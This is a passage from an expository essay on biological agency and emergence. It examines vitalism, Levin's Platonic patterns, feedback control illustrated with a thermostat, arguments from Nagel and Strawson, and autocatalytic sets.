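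He therefore held that E was not physical and called it "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. In his view, entelechy was neither a form of energy nor located in space. It worked by holding back some of the chemical reactions possible in the embryo and letting others go ahead. He thought this required no energy, so it would not break energy conservation. It would still break the causal completeness of physics, because whether a reaction took place would depend on something other than its physical causes.

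This argument is much better than the one from vocabulary, since it starts from a surprising result and rules out an explanation of it. Its weak point is the claim about machines. Driesch was thinking of a single mechanism with each part in one place. He had not considered an arrangement that later biologists found, in which nearly every cell of an embryo contains its own copy of the DNA and copies it before dividing. Two separated cells therefore each have a full set, as do a thousand eggs produced from one cell.

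The cells also need some way to respond to their position. Lewis Wolpert proposed one in 1969, with what he called the French flag problem. Imagine a row of cells of length L. Something keeps the concentration of a chemical at C at one end and at zero at the other, and the chemical spreads between them by diffusion. Once it has settled, its concentration at distance x from the first end is

c(x) = C(1 − x/L).

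Every cell follows the same rule, turning blue if the concentration is above 2C/3, red if it is below C/3, and white in between. Each colour takes up a third of the row. If someone cuts the row in half and each piece restores the values C and zero at its ends, L/2 replaces L in the formula and each piece becomes a complete flag at half the size. A cell's fate still depends on size and relative position, as Driesch said, but his factor E is now a rule that every cell carries.

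Wolpert's model shows that a physical system can do what Driesch thought impossible, but it does not show how real embryos restore their ends. Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis (2005) studied this in frogs, whose embryos can also form well-proportioned animals after being cut in half. Groups of cells at opposite poles of the embryo release related signalling proteins. When the signal from one side falls, cells on the other side compensate by making more of their own protein. When Reversade and De Robertis blocked four of these proteins at once, the embryos could no longer regulate themselves, and their whole outer layer turned into nervous tissue. This result would be surprising if entelechy were responsible for the regulation.

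Sea urchin embryos were also less flexible than Driesch supposed. The first two divisions run from the top of the egg to the bottom, so each of the four cells gets a share of every layer. The third division separates top from bottom. When Sven Hörstadius split embryos along that line in the decades after Driesch's work, the top halves typically became hollow balls of cells rather than whole larvae. A theory based on materials in the egg can explain this difference, but entelechy gives no reason to expect it.

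The mechanisms Driesch could think of failed, so he concluded that no mechanism was possible. Someone could make the same mistake today by arguing that some ability of organisms is beyond physics because nobody has explained it yet.

### Is biological agency a new vital force?

DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that current talk of agency repeats an old error. According to Quanta Magazine, they argue that proponents either use "agency" for something biologists already know about or invoke a "holistic power" that resists mechanistic explanation. Such a power would explain no more than the "vital force" of the 18th century did. DiFrisco also suggested that some people exploit the word's ambiguity to argue for "some quasi-spiritual reality".

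Sultan replied that there is "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in her position. The science writer Philip Ball, whose survey of agency DiFrisco and Gawne had criticized, also replied, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He denies that treating living things as a special kind of matter requires any *élan vital*, the "vital impetus" that vitalists believed in. He thinks physics and chemistry have produced an extremely unusual state of matter that can act in the world, and that one can study how it arises without pretending it isn't real.

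Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error for treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. He regards agency as one of the things that mechanisms explain, like photosynthesis. One could ask what "photosynthesis" explains that isn't already explained by molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but no one concludes that plants don't photosynthesize. Similarly, ice really melts, even though its melting is explained by the jostling of its molecules overcoming the bonds between them.

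The comparison with a vital force contains two accusations, and these replies answer only the first. A vital force was supposed to be something beyond ordinary matter, and neither Sultan nor Ball believes in anything like that. But a vital force was also an empty explanation, and an explanation can be just as empty without mentioning anything immaterial. Saying that an animal moves because of its vital force explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", as a would-be doctor does in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*.

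DiFrisco and Gawne illustrate this second accusation with a healing wound. Someone who says that the wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing cannot predict when healing will fail or explain why. Biologists who study the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell division can at least try to do both. If "because of its agency" were the only explanation agency theorists could give, this objection would be decisive.

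Ball's own example shows how knowing an animal's goals can help predict its behavior. Natural selection has made foxes inclined to chase hares, but a hungry fox that sees a hare may not give chase if it has young to look after, the hare is too far away, or the chase is too dangerous. Someone who knows which of these matters most to the fox can predict what it will do, which they couldn't do just by calling it an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this and say that the predictions come from the fox's nervous system, which natural selection has shaped. The disagreement would then be about whether goals add anything to explanations by mechanism and selection, and neither side of it requires dualism.

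Ball also turns the charge around, arguing that if only human beings count as having cognition, some unknown transition must have given it to them alone. He calls this a "cognitism" that resembles vitalism. This is not quite fair, since DiFrisco and Gawne allow that psychological explanation may also apply to other animals with complex brains, such as primates. They could also regard those brains as fully mechanistic. They still face a hard question about which organisms have cognition, but it does not commit them to a non-physical ingredient.

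DiFrisco and Gawne were attacking the claim that agency is a capacity which neither mechanisms nor natural selection explains. Ball does not defend that claim. He says that only some proponents make it, and concedes that some discussions of agency overreach. He wants a theory that would find what different agents have in common and explain it mechanistically. This protects him from the charge of vitalism, but it does not support the view that goals provide a kind of explanation that mechanisms never could.

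### Levin's patterns from outside physics

One prominent biologist does accept something non-physical. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2025) proposes that the shapes of bodies and the abilities of minds depend partly on patterns that "ingress", or enter, into the physical world. He locates these patterns in what he calls a Platonic space, after Plato's theory of forms, and explicitly describes it as non-physical. He hypothesizes that evolution and engineers build physical "pointers" into this space, which let the patterns through.

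Levin's argument starts from mathematics. Nothing anyone does in the physical world could change the value of *e*, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). Yet mathematical facts help to explain physical ones. In *Platonic Space*, a recorded talk, Levin mentions cicadas, some of which emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. He thinks they do so because these numbers are prime, which helps the insects avoid predators with cycles of their own. (A predator that peaks every three years could meet a 12-year brood every time it emerged, but a 13-year brood only every 39 years.) Levin infers that mathematics influences the physical world and not the other way around. He therefore calls physicalism "dead on arrival" and dualism "basically viable".

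Levin presents the argument up to this point as hard to dispute, although he admits elsewhere that there are other views of what mathematics is. He offers the rest as optional hypotheses. The space might be orderly, so that researchers could explore it systematically, and it might contain goals and kinds of minds as well as numbers and shapes. He even suggests that we are patterns of this kind, looking out at the world through our bodies. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin acknowledges that biologists and physicists strongly disfavor dualist models like his.

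So DiFrisco's remark about a non-material reality does fit one current author, Levin, though he does not call his own view "quasi-spiritual". He thinks science can study the patterns, and he wants to find out by experiment which physical structures go with which patterns. His evidence includes xenobots and anthrobots, small moving clusters that researchers make from frog cells and human cells respectively. No ancestor of a xenobot was selected for being a good xenobot, so Levin argues that a history of selection cannot account for what these clusters do as wholes.

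Levin's argument from mathematics proves less than he claims. It refutes only the kind of physicalism that says everything, including numbers, is physical. When a predator eats a brood of cicadas, the cause of their death is physical, and every other event in the evolution of the 13-year cycle also has a physical cause. The fact that 13 is prime explains the pattern in these events but doesn't cause any of them. Someone can therefore believe in non-physical numbers and still hold that organisms consist only of physical constituents and that physics is causally complete.

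He answers the old objection that a non-physical mind could not affect a physical body by saying that mathematics already makes a difference to physics, so minds doing so would be nothing new. He defends this with two definitions of a cause. Under the first, A causes B if A gives the most insightful explanation of why B happened and not something else. Under the second, A causes B if changing A would have changed B. The first definition would count almost any good explanation as a cause. The second is difficult to apply to mathematics because, by his own account, nobody can change the value of *e*.

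The analogy weakens when Levin extends it to minds. He says the patterns may be active and changing, with some dynamics of their own, as minds would have to be. But mathematical truths never change, which is why it was easy to believe that they stand outside the physical world. An active pattern that affects a frog cell is much more like Driesch's entelechy than like a prime number, and how it affects the cell needs a separate explanation.

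The experiments do not settle the matter either. Frog cells bring abilities that selection shaped in frogs, and a new arrangement of cells can behave in new ways, just as gliders appear in the Game of Life without anyone putting them there. Levin finds this answer pessimistic because he thinks calling something emergent just adds it to a list of surprises. But people who believe in weak emergence can look for general laws about which arrangements produce which behaviour, and they would be studying the same thing as Levin. Levin also reports unexpected abilities in simple sorting algorithms. In a deterministic program, each state of the machine determines the next, so these abilities give no reason to think anything outside the machine intervened.

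### How agents came about and what an agent is

One can also hold that agent words have no physical translation and that nothing non-physical is involved, without offering the kind of mechanistic theory that Ball wants. The philosopher John McDowell defended a position like this for human thought and action in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that understanding someone as acting for a reason is different in kind from understanding events as instances of laws of nature. People learn to respond to reasons through their upbringing, as they learn a language, and he called this ability "second nature" to emphasize that it is natural. He rejected the assumption that "natural" has to mean "describable in the terms of natural science".

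People who take this view, often called non-reductive naturalism, distinguish causal questions, about how something came about or what makes it work, from constitutive questions, about what it is to be that thing. A causal account of checkmate could trace the movement of the player's hand back through her nerves, and the rules back through the history of chess. Someone could know all of this without knowing what checkmate is, namely that the king is under attack and has no legal way out of it. Similarly, biologists might explain how every agent on Earth evolved and how each of its parts works, and still not have explained what it is to be an agent.

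The position came up in 2021 in the comments under "The Plan", a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who wanted to start by clearing up confusions about agency. One commenter, who had studied philosophy, warned against expecting a general theory of what agents are. The commenter took the evaluative concepts of biology and psychology as basic, naming McDowell as the best example of this approach, and held that human intelligence differs in kind from that of animals and chess computers. Another reader asked whether this meant that some influence from outside physics made human beings what they are. A further objection was that people are made of parts and that some route must lead from a large cloud of hydrogen to human beings, so no gap along the way can be impossible to cross.

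The commenter replied that there may be an ordinary causal account of human evolution, but that we should not expect it to explain what having a mind or a goal consists in. In the commenter's view, appealing to souls or spirits does not help, because it tries to answer that question by adding another cause. The commenter compared this to mathematics, where someone who asks for an explanation of why a theorem is true in terms of brains or evolution has misunderstood what mathematics is about.

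The commenter answers the question about outside influences by denying that there are any. Pointing out that a route leads from hydrogen to people is no objection to someone who already accepts that it does. The critics could know every step of that route and still disagree about where the first agent appeared, but their disagreement would then be about what an agent is.

But the reply leaves out how facts about agency depend on facts about parts. If two organisms with exactly the same molecules in the same arrangement, the same surroundings and the same history could differ in whether they have a goal, something other than the physical facts would make the difference, and dualism would return. If they could not differ, the physical facts fix which things are agents, and it is reasonable to ask why they fix it in this way. Calling this question confused is not enough, because answering it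 does not require translating "goal" into the language of physics. The comparison with mathematics does not help, because agents come into existence and die when their matter changes, whereas theorems do not become true on a particular day.

One of the critics' later points, that a causal history limits what its result can be like, is also stronger than the remark about hydrogen. The human genome is finite, a person takes in a finite amount of information while growing up, and humans evolved by small steps that each had to produce a viable organism. These limits don't establish what an agent is, but they count against a theory on which human agency is so different from everything before it that no series of small changes could have led to it. The commenter never claimed that human agency was different in that way. Small changes can add up to a difference in kind, as they did for flight, but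 someone who says so still has to explain what the difference is.

Science can also answer some constitutive questions. Chemists explained what oxygen is in terms of its parts when they found that to be oxygen is to have eight protons in the nucleus. Non-reductive naturalists need some reason to think that agency is different. They often say that goals involve standards of success and failure, which purely causal accounts either leave out or tacitly assume.

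### Fulda's two demands

Fulda accepts that agency is unlike oxygen but still wants an account of how it fits into the physical world. His standard for what counts as natural places two demands on a theory of agency. The first, causal location, is to specify which physical conditions give rise to agency without mentioning goals. The second, explanatory indispensability, is to show that goals explain something that nothing else does. Causal location is needed to remove the suspicion of what he calls a "vitalist ghost in the molecular machine", and explanatory indispensability is needed to give us a reason to keep talking about goals.

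Fulda thinks each of the two main theories he considers meets one demand but not the other. The organisational account, developed by Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, identifies an organism's goal with maintaining the organisation that keeps it going. A bacterium's flagellum, the rotating filament that drives it through water, serves this goal by carrying the bacterium towards food. The account explains what agency is physically, but Fulda objects that it turns every explanation by goals into a causal explanation of how the system persists. He adds that it gets some goals wrong, because an animal may try to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, even though failing would not normally kill it.

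Walsh's ecological account starts from behaviour instead. It describes an organism by its goals, its repertoire of possible responses, and its "affordances", which are features of its situation that help or hinder it in reaching those goals. For example, a patch of glucose is an opportunity to feed for a bacterium that can digest it, but not for an organism that can't use it. Each of these three concepts is defined partly in terms of the others, and none is defined in physical terms. The account can therefore explain why an organism would have responded differently in different conditions, but it doesn't describe the internal workings that produce the response.

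Fulda poses a dilemma between what he calls causal reductionism and teleological primitivism. Under the first, we can say what agency is physically, but goals lose their distinctive role in explanation. Under the second, goals keep that role, but we have nothing specific to say about how they fit into the physical world.

Fulda thinks the dilemma arises because people expect every natural thing to be like oxygen, which is defined by its physical make-up. Physicists instead define superconductivity by its large-scale behaviour, and then use the theory of electrons to explain how particular materials produce that behaviour. Fulda proposes to treat agency in the same two stages. The ecological account would describe what agents are and what their goals explain, and the organisational account would explain how living things come to be agents, without defining agency. No one would have to translate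 agent words into physical words, or posit anything non-physical to make up for the lack of a translation. This leaves open whether an agent, so understood, causes anything that its molecules do not.

Fulda offers no derivation of agency comparable to the one physicists have for superconductivity. In 1959 the physicist Lev Gor'kov derived the Ginzburg-Landau equations from the theory of paired electrons, for temperatures close to the critical temperature. Physicists therefore know why electrons that pair up behave on a large scale as superconductors do. Fulda says which organisation is likely to underlie agency, but not why parts organised in that way should produce something that changes its behaviour to reach a goal.

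## How a whole can have a goal that no part has

Wholes often have properties that all their parts lack. A triangle has three corners, though none of its sides does, and the word "cat" means an animal, though none of its letters does. Claim 3 of the original puzzle, that whatever consists wholly of parts without goals has no goals, sounds obvious if one assumes that this cannot happen. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole has or lacks a property merely because each of its parts does.

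The inference does work for some properties. In classical physics the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, so a whole with massless parts would have no mass. Arrangement makes no difference, which is why a wall weighs the same as a heap of the same bricks. (Even mass loses this feature in relativity. A single photon has no mass, but a pair of photons flying apart in opposite directions does, because the mass of the pair depends on how they move relative to each other.)

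The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran recounts in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) that John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction in 1843. Mill separated causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, such as forces in mechanics, from causes whose joint effect is not. George Henry Lewes later introduced the word "emergent" for the second kind of effect.

Anyone who defends claim 3 therefore needs a reason to think goals are like classical mass, but persistence and plasticity suggest they are not. Whether a thing would take another route if blocked depends on how its parts would affect one another, and therefore on how they are connected, which a list of the parts leaves out. This only removes a bad argument for claim 3, however. Refuting the claim takes an example of parts without goals whose connections give the whole a goal.

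### A room that returns to 20 degrees

Suppose that a room at temperature T loses heat at the rate h(T − T_out), where T_out is the temperature outside and h measures how badly the walls insulate. A thermometer, a dial set to a target T\* and a controller make the heater supply heat at the rate K(T\* − T). The colder the room is compared with the target, the more heat it gets. The temperature stops changing when the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

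K(T\* − T) = h(T − T_out), so T = (h·T_out + K·T\*)/(h + K).

The room settles at a weighted average of the outdoor temperature and the target. With h = 1, K = 9 and T\* = 20, the room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 19 when it is 10 outside. A heater without a thermometer that always supplies 18 units of heat would also keep the room at 18 when it is 0 outside, but the room would reach 28 when it is 10 outside.

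The room with the controller still falls short of 20 because this heater supplies heat only while there is an error. At exactly 20 degrees it would supply nothing and the room would cool. Engineers solve this by adding a term that sums the error over time, which is called integral feedback. The sum grows while the room is below 20, so the heater supplies more heat, and it shrinks while the room is above 20. The sum stays constant only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at exactly 20. The table compares the three heaters, and its last column covers the case where an open window doubles h.

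| Heater | 0 outside | 10 outside | 0 outside, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output of 18 | 18 | 28 | 9 |
| Output proportional to the error | 18 | 19 | 16.4 |
| The same, plus the accumulated error | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The third heater ends up supplying 20 units of heat on the cold day, 10 on the mild day and 40 with the window open, although no part of it measures the outdoor temperature or the state of the window. It fails if it lacks the power to replace the lost heat, and it cannot cool a room that is too hot because it is 25 degrees outside. Within those limits, it shows persistence, because the room returns to 20 degrees after a disturbance, and plasticity, because the room reaches 20 degrees from any colder starting temperature.

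None of the components aims at 20. The thermometer registers whatever the temperature is, the heating element turns current into heat, and the controller subtracts and adds. The dial comes closest, because it points to 20, but it cannot warm anything on its own. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the simple proportional heater supplies 9(T − 20) instead of 9(20 − T). If it is 0 outside, a room that starts at 18 now gets no heat and cools to 0. A room that starts at 24 gets 36 units of heat while losing 24, so it gets hotter until the heater reaches its limit. The goal belonged to the original loop, because the parts are the same and the dial still points to 20, but nothing brings the room to that temperature any longer.

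The heater also meets DiFrisco and Gawne's requirement that something other than the outcome should determine what a system's goal is. The proportional heater leaves the room at 18 or 19, but neither is its goal, because it is still supplying heat at both temperatures. An experimenter who measured its output at several room temperatures would find that it drops to zero at 20, and so could identify 20 as the goal even if the heater never brings the room to that temperature.

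### Purpose as control by error

The idea of explaining purpose by feedback comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They proposed to call behaviour teleological when the difference between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and a goal.

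Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that only some machines have a purpose of this kind. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not work towards a final state. People use guns for purposes, but they can fire them just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose of this kind, because it uses signals from the target to correct its course along the way. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also distinguished active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes from outside. This is another reason to exclude the marble in the bowl, which supplies none of the energy for its motion.

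Their account avoids the old worry that a goal would have to act backwards in time. The heater responds to the room's present temperature, not to the future state in which the room is at 20. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that people had discredited teleology by defining it as a cause that comes after its effect, and had then rejected purpose as well. On their definition, a system can be both deterministic and teleological. The psychologist Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, goes further and holds that the usual model, in which causes precede effects, does not apply to negative feedback. That seems too strong, because every cause in the loop still comes before its effect. The heat supplied at any moment affects the temperature a little later, which in turn affects the heat supplied after that.

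The account also explains some failures. If a machine that steers towards a light overshoots badly, the correction can overshoot further in the opposite direction, and the swings grow until the machine misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. DiFrisco and Gawne complain that saying "the organism has the goal of healing" doesn't let us predict when healing will fail, but a theory of feedback can at least predict when and how a movement towards a goal will go wrong.

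Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who helped found cybernetics, recalled that its early meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had applied feedback to all goal-directed activity, "from steam engines to human societies". In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, he wrote that what mattered in both organisms and machines was signals in closed paths, not energy. This is why systems made of such different materials can have the same kind of goal. A thermometer's signal may carry a tiny fraction of the energy of the heat it controls, and a gas boiler works as well as an electric heater if the loop is the same.

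A system can pursue a goal without receiving signals from it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues got this detail wrong in their 1943 paper, which said that attaining a goal requires signals from the goal at some time. Someone can search a house for keys that a thief has taken, even though the keys send no signals to anyone in the house. The heater also receives no signals from a room at 20 degrees, because that room doesn't exist yet. It only needs to compare the present temperature with a setting it carries.

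But someone else chose the setting. The heater would hold the room at 30 just as readily, and nothing about it makes 20 the right temperature. Its goal is derived, which matters again for artificial systems in general. A defender of claim 3 can therefore retreat to a narrower claim, that a whole made of parts without goals has no goal *unless something with goals gives it one*. The heater is not a counterexample to this claim. But the retreat gives up the original argument, because the parts and their connections are enough to make the room return to 20. If a heater with the same wiring came together by accident, the room would still return to 20. Whether 20 would then be the heater's goal depends on where goals come from, and no longer on whether a whole can have what its parts lack.

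### Nagel and Strawson against emergence

Some philosophers accept that many properties arise from arrangement but think that experience cannot. Their argument is the most serious one available to a defender of claim 3, because it does not rest on the fallacy of composition. Thomas Nagel gave a version of it in an essay called "Panpsychism", in *Mortal Questions* (1979). It has four premises, which *Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism* sets out:

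- Organisms consist only of matter.
- Mental states are not physical properties, and physical properties alone do not imply them.
- Mental states are real properties of organisms.
- Nothing truly emerges. The properties of a complex system, apart from its relations to other things, derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another when combined in that way.

Nagel concludes that the basic constituents of matter must have mental, or at least "protomental", properties even when they are not part of a living thing.

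Nagel's argument against emergence doesn't apply to the heater, since his phrase "their effects on each other when so combined" covers feedback. He rules out only strong emergence. In 2012 he still preferred an explanation that starts from elements available everywhere to one with special laws that, in words quoted by Closer To Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, operate "only late in the game". Weak emergence needs no special laws. The ordinary laws of heat flow apply whether a room has the heater, a heater with swapped wires or no heater.

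The argument therefore depends on the premise that physical properties do not imply mental ones. Double (1983), in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical*, objects that Nagel never made clear in what sense mental properties are non-physical. But even if Nagel is right about experience, the same premise about goals is much less plausible. The physical facts about the heater and the walls imply that the room will settle at 20, and working this out takes a few lines of algebra.

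Galen Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, explains in more detail why experience should be special. He starts from the claims that experience certainly exists and that everything concrete is physical, from which it follows that experience is physical. Most physicalists add that matter is in itself wholly non-experiential, and that experience emerges when such matter forms a brain. Strawson thinks this is impossible, because if Y emerges from X, something about X must account for Y. Otherwise the emergence would be "brute", meaning that nothing in the nature of things explains it, and he regards brute emergence as a miracle every time it occurs.

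Strawson agrees that a whole can often be something that none of its parts is. Eleven people can be a cricket team, although none of them is one. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, because at some temperatures the molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. This explanation succeeds because it uses only one family of concepts, which includes shape, mass, charge, position and motion. Strawson thinks no such explanation could lead from those concepts to what it is like to see red. He compares the attempt to making something extended in space out of points that have no extension, which he considers absurd. He concludes that at least some of the ultimate constituents of matter must already involve experience, and bets that all of them do.

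The obvious reply to Strawson is that vitalists said the same about life and were wrong. He answers by considering life apart from any experience that goes with it, which he calls "life\*", and says that "Life\* reduces, experience doesn't." In his view, if a machine copied a child atom by atom, physics, chemistry and biology could explain all the child's life\* functions but none of its experience. A bacterium's search for food, apart from anything the bacterium may feel, would belong to life\*. So Strawson, the leading modern critic of emergence, gives no support to claim 3 if an agent need not be conscious.

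Strawson's argument does apply to the experiences of human agents. A thirsty person looks for water and also feels thirsty. If Strawson is right, wholly non-experiential matter could explain the looking but not the feeling.

A heater that lets the room fall to 15 degrees has failed, but a stone that cools to 15 degrees has not, and the equations for the room's temperature contain no term for failure. An opponent of emergence could argue that standards of success cannot come from matter without standards, just as Strawson argues that experience cannot come from matter without experience. This is a better objection than the one from composition, but it lacks the premise that gives Strawson's argument its force. He can insist that experience is real because even an illusion of experience would be an experience, whereas someone can deny that a bacterium has a standard of success without contradicting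 himself. Emergentists still have to explain where a standard comes from when nobody has set it, but the objection does not show that they cannot.

The philosopher Philip Goff replies that Strawson's alternative, panpsychism, also requires brute emergence, because panpsychists must explain how the tiny experiences of particles make up the experience of a whole person. Strawson admits that this problem seems very large. People who say that an agent's parts were small agents all along face a similar problem.

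### Agents at every level

Small goals do not automatically add up to a large one. Five hundred people crossing a railway station each have a destination, but the crowd as a whole has none. Even if molecules had goals, one would still have to explain why the bacterium they form has the goal of finding food, and the explanation would have to include how the molecules are connected. Emergentists need the same explanation, so although crediting the parts with goals may avoid the contradiction among the three claims, it does not make the whole's goal any easier to explain.

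In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), the computer scientist Richard Watson tries to explain how a whole can have a goal that no part has, building on ideas of Levin and his collaborator Chris Fields. He asks whether something is *more* of an agent than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent in absolute terms. We can therefore compare an organism with its cells without first deciding whether the cells are agents.

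Watson begins with a ball rolling down a slope. It stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is a much deeper one beyond the next rise. An intelligent traveller who wanted to get as low as possible would climb over the rise. Watson takes this ability to accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour has to depend on information about the landscape, so a random jolt that throws the ball over the rise does not count. Momentum counts very slightly, because a moving ball carries a trace of the slopes it has already crossed.

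He then replaces the single ball with many parts that constrain one another. Take two parts, each of which can be in state 0 or state 1, and suppose that their "frustration", the extent to which they get in each other's way, is as follows:

| State of the two parts | Frustration |
|---|---|
| Both 0 | 2 |
| One 0, the other 1 | 3 |
| Both 1 | 0 |

If both parts are in state 0 and each changes only when this immediately reduces the frustration, neither will change, because changing one alone raises the frustration from 2 to 3. An internal connection that makes them change together would take them to the state with no frustration. Watson considers a system whose organisation does this more of an agent than its parts. The organisation helps the parts do better what they already tended to do.

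Such connections can form without a designer. Watson describes networks in which disturbances repeatedly scramble the parts' states, the parts settle again, and the connections between them gradually change. Each part follows only its own short-sighted interest, but the effect is the same as a simple form of learning, so the network as a whole can get better at finding states with little frustration. He thinks something similar distinguishes an animal from a loose colony of cells. Cells on their own do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that survive for decades on dry land.

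This is a useful way to measure how much organisation adds, but it does not explain where goals come from. Watson judges a whole by how well it serves the goals of its parts, and he lets the observer choose those goals, even arbitrarily. He admits that this looks like "robbing Peter to pay Paul". If a ball is not *supposed* to go downhill, then a system that brings it lower has produced a different result but not a better one. His account is therefore compatible both with agency at every level and with parts that have no goals.

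Levin and others have a further reason for attributing some agency to lower levels. If human minds and the simplest organisms lie on one continuum, evolution did not have to make agency appear suddenly. DiFrisco and Gawne made their comparison with flight to counter this reasoning. Birds did not acquire flight suddenly either, but to explain how it evolved, one has to say what their wingless ancestors had and how that changed. Calling the earlier trait a small amount of flight only gives it the name of the later one. They add that people have used the same reasoning to conclude that elementary particles are slightly conscious.

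The heater shows that they are right about this inference. When the temperature outside rises by 10 degrees, the room with the proportional heater warms by 10h/(h + K) degrees. With h = 1, that is 1 degree if K is 9, 5 degrees if K is 1, and the full 10 degrees if K is 0. Regulation increases smoothly with K but is absent at K = 0, so something can come in degrees and develop without a jump even if it was completely absent at the start.

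But the example also limits what the flight objection can prove. A room with K = 1 does regulate its temperature, only poorly. Someone who says that a bacterium has less agency than a cheetah may be making the same kind of claim, provided they can name a quantity that is smaller for the bacterium, such as the number of kinds of obstacle it can get around. The objection is strongest against the claim that molecules have agency, because nobody has identified such a quantity that is greater than zero for a molecule.

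### Barandiaran's middle position

Barandiaran presents emergence as an alternative to both dualism and reductionism. He denies both the dualist claim that agents need a separate substance or realm and the reductionist claim that one can deduce all the properties of things from lower levels. His example is a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule of sound energy but can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. He thinks this difference calls for an explanation that mentions reasons as well as forces.

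The difference in energy alone does not establish this, because a spark can set off a warehouse full of gunpowder and nobody thinks gunpowder has reasons. In both cases the trigger releases stored energy. The travellers differ from the gunpowder in that they would change their route if a road were closed.

It is less clear how far Barandiaran's view differs from reductionism. He says that nobody could deduce an agent's goals from any set of general physical laws or any knowledge of its constituents. But he also says that the whole organisation is nothing different from a detailed understanding of all the constituents *and all their relationships*. The two statements are consistent if the deduction fails only when one leaves out the arrangement. Likewise, nobody could work out which way round the heater's wires are from the laws of heat flow or a list of its components. In this report's terms,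 this is weak emergence, and a reductionist who counts the arrangement among the physical facts can accept it. Barandiaran's further claim, that organised wholes have causal powers of their own, is harder to reconcile with reductionism and raises the problem of downward causation.

Barandiaran's more useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of emergence. In structural emergence, many similar constituents produce a pattern under given conditions, as when water freezes into crystals. In organisational emergence, different parts do different jobs that together keep the whole in existence. Barandiaran locates agency in organisational systems and sets three conditions for it. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, must itself be a source of what it does, and must act according to a goal or norm. In the basic case, he thinks, the norm comes from what the system needs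 to keep going.

The heater meets these conditions poorly. People decide whether the thermometer on the wall counts as part of it, its energy comes through a cable, and a person chose its target temperature. Its parts do different jobs, but none helps maintain the heater, which would wear out even in a room at exactly 20 degrees. Barandiaran thinks that protocells, simple precursors of living cells, could meet all three conditions, because the chemical reactions inside them would produce both the molecules that keep the reactions going and the membrane that holds them together.

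## How molecules can form a system that maintains itself

Unlike the heater, a bacterium makes its own replacement parts. Its enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, eventually break down, and other molecules in the cell build new ones. Those molecules break down too, and enzymes help the cell replace them.

A cell seems to need all its parts before it can make any of them, so it is not obvious how molecules without goals could have formed one. Theoretical biologists have proposed several steps from ordinary chemistry to a system that maintains itself. A good test of each step is whether a flame or a hurricane also meets the condition it describes. Both persist by using energy, but hardly anyone thinks that either acts for a goal, so a condition they meet cannot be enough to make something an agent.

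### Autocatalytic sets

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In 1971 Kauffman suggested that a mixture of molecules could supply the catalysts for making one another, even if none of them could copy itself. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, gives an exact version of the idea. He starts with a list of reactions, a record of which molecules catalyse which reactions, and some "food" molecules that the surroundings supply. A group of reactions is an autocatalytic set if the food, together with what the group can make from it, includes:

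- every reactant that the group uses;
- at least one catalyst for each reaction in the group.

In 2004 Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel published a method for finding such sets in any network of reactions:

1. List everything the reactions could make from the food, ignoring for the moment whether they have catalysts.
2. Discard every reaction that has a reactant missing from the list, or that has no catalyst on it.
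3. Repeat both steps with the remaining reactions until no more drop out.

The reactions that remain form the largest autocatalytic set in the network. If none remain, the network doesn't contain one.

Suppose the food consists of two small molecules, a and b, which can join into chains, and that there are three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: a + b → ab | ba | Stays | Stays |
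| r2: b + a → ba | ab | Stays | Stays |
| r3: ab + a → aba | x | Drops out | |

The first list contains a, b, ab, ba and aba. Reaction r3 has both its reactants, but nothing makes its catalyst, x, so r3 drops out. The second list contains a, b, ab and ba, which is everything r1 and r2 need, so the procedure stops. The molecules ab and ba each help to make the other, so together they make more of both, although neither copies itself. Without r2, there would be no ba to catalyse r1, and the whole set would be gone.

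Larger networks can take more rounds of removal because removing one reaction can leave another without a catalyst. In a six-reaction example from Hordijk, one reaction has no catalyst and is removed first. Its product was the only catalyst for another reaction, which is removed next. The remaining four form an autocatalytic set.

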